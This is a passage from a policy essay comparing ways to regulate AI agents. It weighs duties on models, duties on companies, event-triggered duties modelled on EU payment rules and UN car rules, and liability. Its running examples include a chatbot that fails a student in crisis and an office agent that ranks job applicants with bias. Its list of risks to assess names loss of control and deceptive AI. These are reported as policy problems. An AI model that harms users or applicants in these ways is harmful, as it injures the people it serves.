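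Developers who sign the code agree to consider what software others will build around the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. They carry out a full risk assessment before release and lighter checks at set trigger points afterwards. A trigger can be a date, a change in who has access, or a new "affordance" (something the model can do, such as use a tool). According to Gardhouse and colleagues, developers must also test how a model behaves as part of an agent that takes a series of actions. Every developer must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can also decide whether it counts as having systemic risk.

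Attaching duties to models is attractive because one developer can fix a fault for thousands of products. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which is more reliable than having every agent builder add a filter. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the code will give leading developers a powerful incentive to adopt safer practices. In the homework session, the chatbot's behaviour after a hundred messages depends partly on the model's training, which a school that supplied the chatbot couldn't change.

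But the model's developer can't see the supermarket's spreadsheet, and a biased ranking of forty people is far below the scale of harm that the code addresses. Faroldi also objects that the code identifies the dangers of agents but relies on measures suited to simpler tools, such as filtering inputs and outputs, even though an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. That is slightly unfair, since the code also includes some emerging safeguards for agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati make the narrower complaint that the code doesn't explain how far "foreseeable" integration extends, or whether developers are responsible for harm that arises only when agents interact.

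A supporter could reply that the trigger points deal with part of this problem, because a developer that gives its model an email tool can test the model again. This doesn't help when a customer connects the tool, because the developer may never know.

### Duties for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the main rules for the most advanced AI to the companies that develop it. They think model-based triggers go out of date too quickly. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but OpenAI's small o1-mini, which almost certainly used fewer, was better at coding and mathematics than many larger models. Models like o1-mini also improve when they have more time to work on an answer, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

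Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this approach to bank regulation. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. The duties could range from publishing safety information to inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants.

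Under a model-based rule, somebody has to decide whether a new tool, a small update or a combination of old models counts as a new model, and agents make this problem worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid it by having the company report major new capabilities at regular intervals, and report any decision likely to increase the risk substantially, whatever the company calls it.

A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and employment law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, this would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems made by smaller companies. The office agent's supplier could easily be one of those companies. Gardhouse and colleagues see the same gap in the laws that California and New York have passed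 for large developers.

Company duties might still help with warnings that accumulate over months and across many chats, as in the *Raine* complaint, which the other approaches tend to miss. A duty to have staff and procedures for acting on such warnings fits a company better than a single model or use. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose this, since they focus mainly on dangers such as deceptive AI, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

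US law has moved toward placing duties on companies. By August 2026, three states had passed laws on developers' safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that all three leading developers have retreated from their own commitments or worked around them. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

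### Duties triggered by an action

Some laws already attach a duty to an event. California's crisis-referral rule for companion chatbots applies regardless of what the conversation was about before. Supporters of this approach would say that the duty begins when the danger arises, and that a supplier can't avoid it by changing its advertising.

Such a duty works only if someone can define the event that triggers it and software can detect that event. Two older sets of rules show that this can be done, but under conditions that agents often don't meet.

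### Payments: checks that depend on size and fraud

EU payment law normally requires "strong customer authentication" for an electronic payment, which means the customer must give two independent kinds of proof, such as a password and a fingerprint. The exceptions in the Commission's Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 include online payments of up to €30, as long as the exempt payments since the customer last authenticated this way either total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

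Larger online payments can also be exempt if the payment provider analyses each one in real time, finds no warning signs and keeps its overall fraud rate below a set limit. That limit is lower for larger payments.

| Payment of up to | Highest permitted fraud rate for cards | Highest permitted fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

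The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of that type. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% could skip the check on a €240 purchase but not on one for €400. If its rate stays above the limit for two quarters in a row, it loses the exemption for payments of that size.

Much of this would suit agents. The duty grows with the stakes, and a company keeps its freedom only while its results are good. The running total makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting one large payment into several small ones, as the manager might split a ranking into harmless-looking steps. When the customer approves an online payment, the approval covers only that amount and recipient.

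The comparison with payments fails partly because the stakes of an agent's task are harder to measure. The amount of a payment is known before anyone sends it, but a ranking of forty applicants has no equivalent figure. Fraud rates are fairly reliable because customers notice missing money, whereas rejected applicants rarely learn that an agent misjudged them. Authentication also addresses a different problem, since it confirms that the right person is paying. The manager who asked for the ranking would easily pass that test.

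### Driving: a car that must notice its own limits

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep to their lane on a motorway without the driver's attention. It allows this only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version set a maximum speed of 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since 2023 raised it to 130 km/h.

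The manufacturer must declare the kinds of situation in which the car will hand back control, and the car must detect every situation in which it needs to and signal the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts braking to a stop at no more than 4 m/s², normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The car also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it has detected fewer than two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and 15 seconds later it signals the driver to take over.

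When the car knows that its permitted stretch of road is about to end, it must ask early enough to be able to stop first. At speed v, with a response time t and braking a, the distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/2a

At 130 km/h, the vehicle travels roughly 361 metres in the ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking, for a total of 524 metres. Agents need the same kind of margin, measured in steps. In the office session, that margin is zero unless the software holds the emails.

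Sensors and maps can detect the car's limits, such as its speed, the type of road and the weather. Nobody has a comparable sensor for detecting that a spreadsheet is now being used to decide who gets a job. The car also has a driver whose availability it can check and who usually wants to avoid a crash. The office agent would hand control back to the manager who asked for the ranking, and HR can't review forty applications in ten seconds. Finally, a car that has stopped in its lane is usually safer than one that drives on without a driver, whereas a chatbot that stops answering may leave the student in more danger.

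Under the driving rules, before regulators approve a car for sale, they test whether it can detect its own limits. Approval of an AI agent before sale can likewise include duties triggered by events, and the provider would have to test the detector for those events.

### Leaving more to liability

Liability for outcomes doesn't require anyone to predict how people will use an agent. A court looks at what happened, and companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it in whatever way they think best. The AI Act gives injured people no right to sue, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, but those people can sue under other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It allows claims for medically recognised psychological injury but not for discrimination or purely financial loss, so it could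 help the student but probably not the applicants.

Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* explains why courts may struggle. AI can harm many people at once, it is hard to prove what caused the harm, and some of the danger consists of harm that hasn't happened yet. If q is the chance that an injured person finds out, sues and wins, and D is the damage, the company expects to pay only

q × D

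Suppose an unfair rejection costs an applicant €10,000 and 2% of such applicants would win a case. The company then expects to pay €200 per unfair rejection, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that to prevent a €10,000 loss.

Supporters can reply that the law could raise either number. Courts could award fifty times the damage to make up for the cases that never reach them, though companies would resist this, some couldn't pay, and money can't compensate for a death. Notices and logs would make it easier for applicants to discover and prove their case, but a law that required them would again need a trigger, such as a listed use or an event during the session.

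### What the disagreement is about

Part of the dispute is about which harms matter most. Someone worried about biological weapons has good reason to start by placing duties on a handful of large developers, while someone worried about job applicants has good reason to start with employers. The two could consistently accept each other's rules.

Supporters of the different approaches would still disagree about who can recognise danger soon enough to act. Supporters of use lists trust legislators to know the dangerous uses in advance. Supporters of model and company duties trust the developer, which knows the technology best. Action-based duties depend on software or people noticing the danger during the session, and liability depends on victims and courts finding it afterwards. The disagreement is partly about facts, so evidence could change people's minds.

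| Duties attach to | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Most serious harm occurs in listed uses | Much of it occurs in sessions like the student's |
| Models | Retraining a model reduces failures in every product that runs on it | The same model fails far more often in some products than in others |
| Companies | Mandatory reports lead developers to fix dangers early | Smaller companies' agents cause much of the harm |
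| Actions | Detectors catch most serious events with few false alarms | Reviewers can't agree on what counts as an event |
| Outcomes | Victims usually find out, and courts decide quickly | Most victims never find out, or cases take years |

There is little evidence so far. In the European Commission's review, only about a tenth of the 3,791 incidents seemed to fall within Annex III's eight areas, and a considerable number of those didn't clearly match a listed use. But the incident database relies mostly on news reports, which are more likely to cover a deepfake than an unfair shortlist. Bisconti and colleagues' results are mixed on whether duties should attach to models. Changing the surrounding software greatly reduced one model's failures but made little difference to another's.

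A random sample of real sessions would help with several rows of the table. Reviewers could record whether anyone suffered harm, whether the use was on the list, which company could have prevented the harm, and how early a detector gave warning. They would also need to contact some of the people affected, because the log of the office session ends when the agent saves the sheet, before any of the forty applicants has replied.
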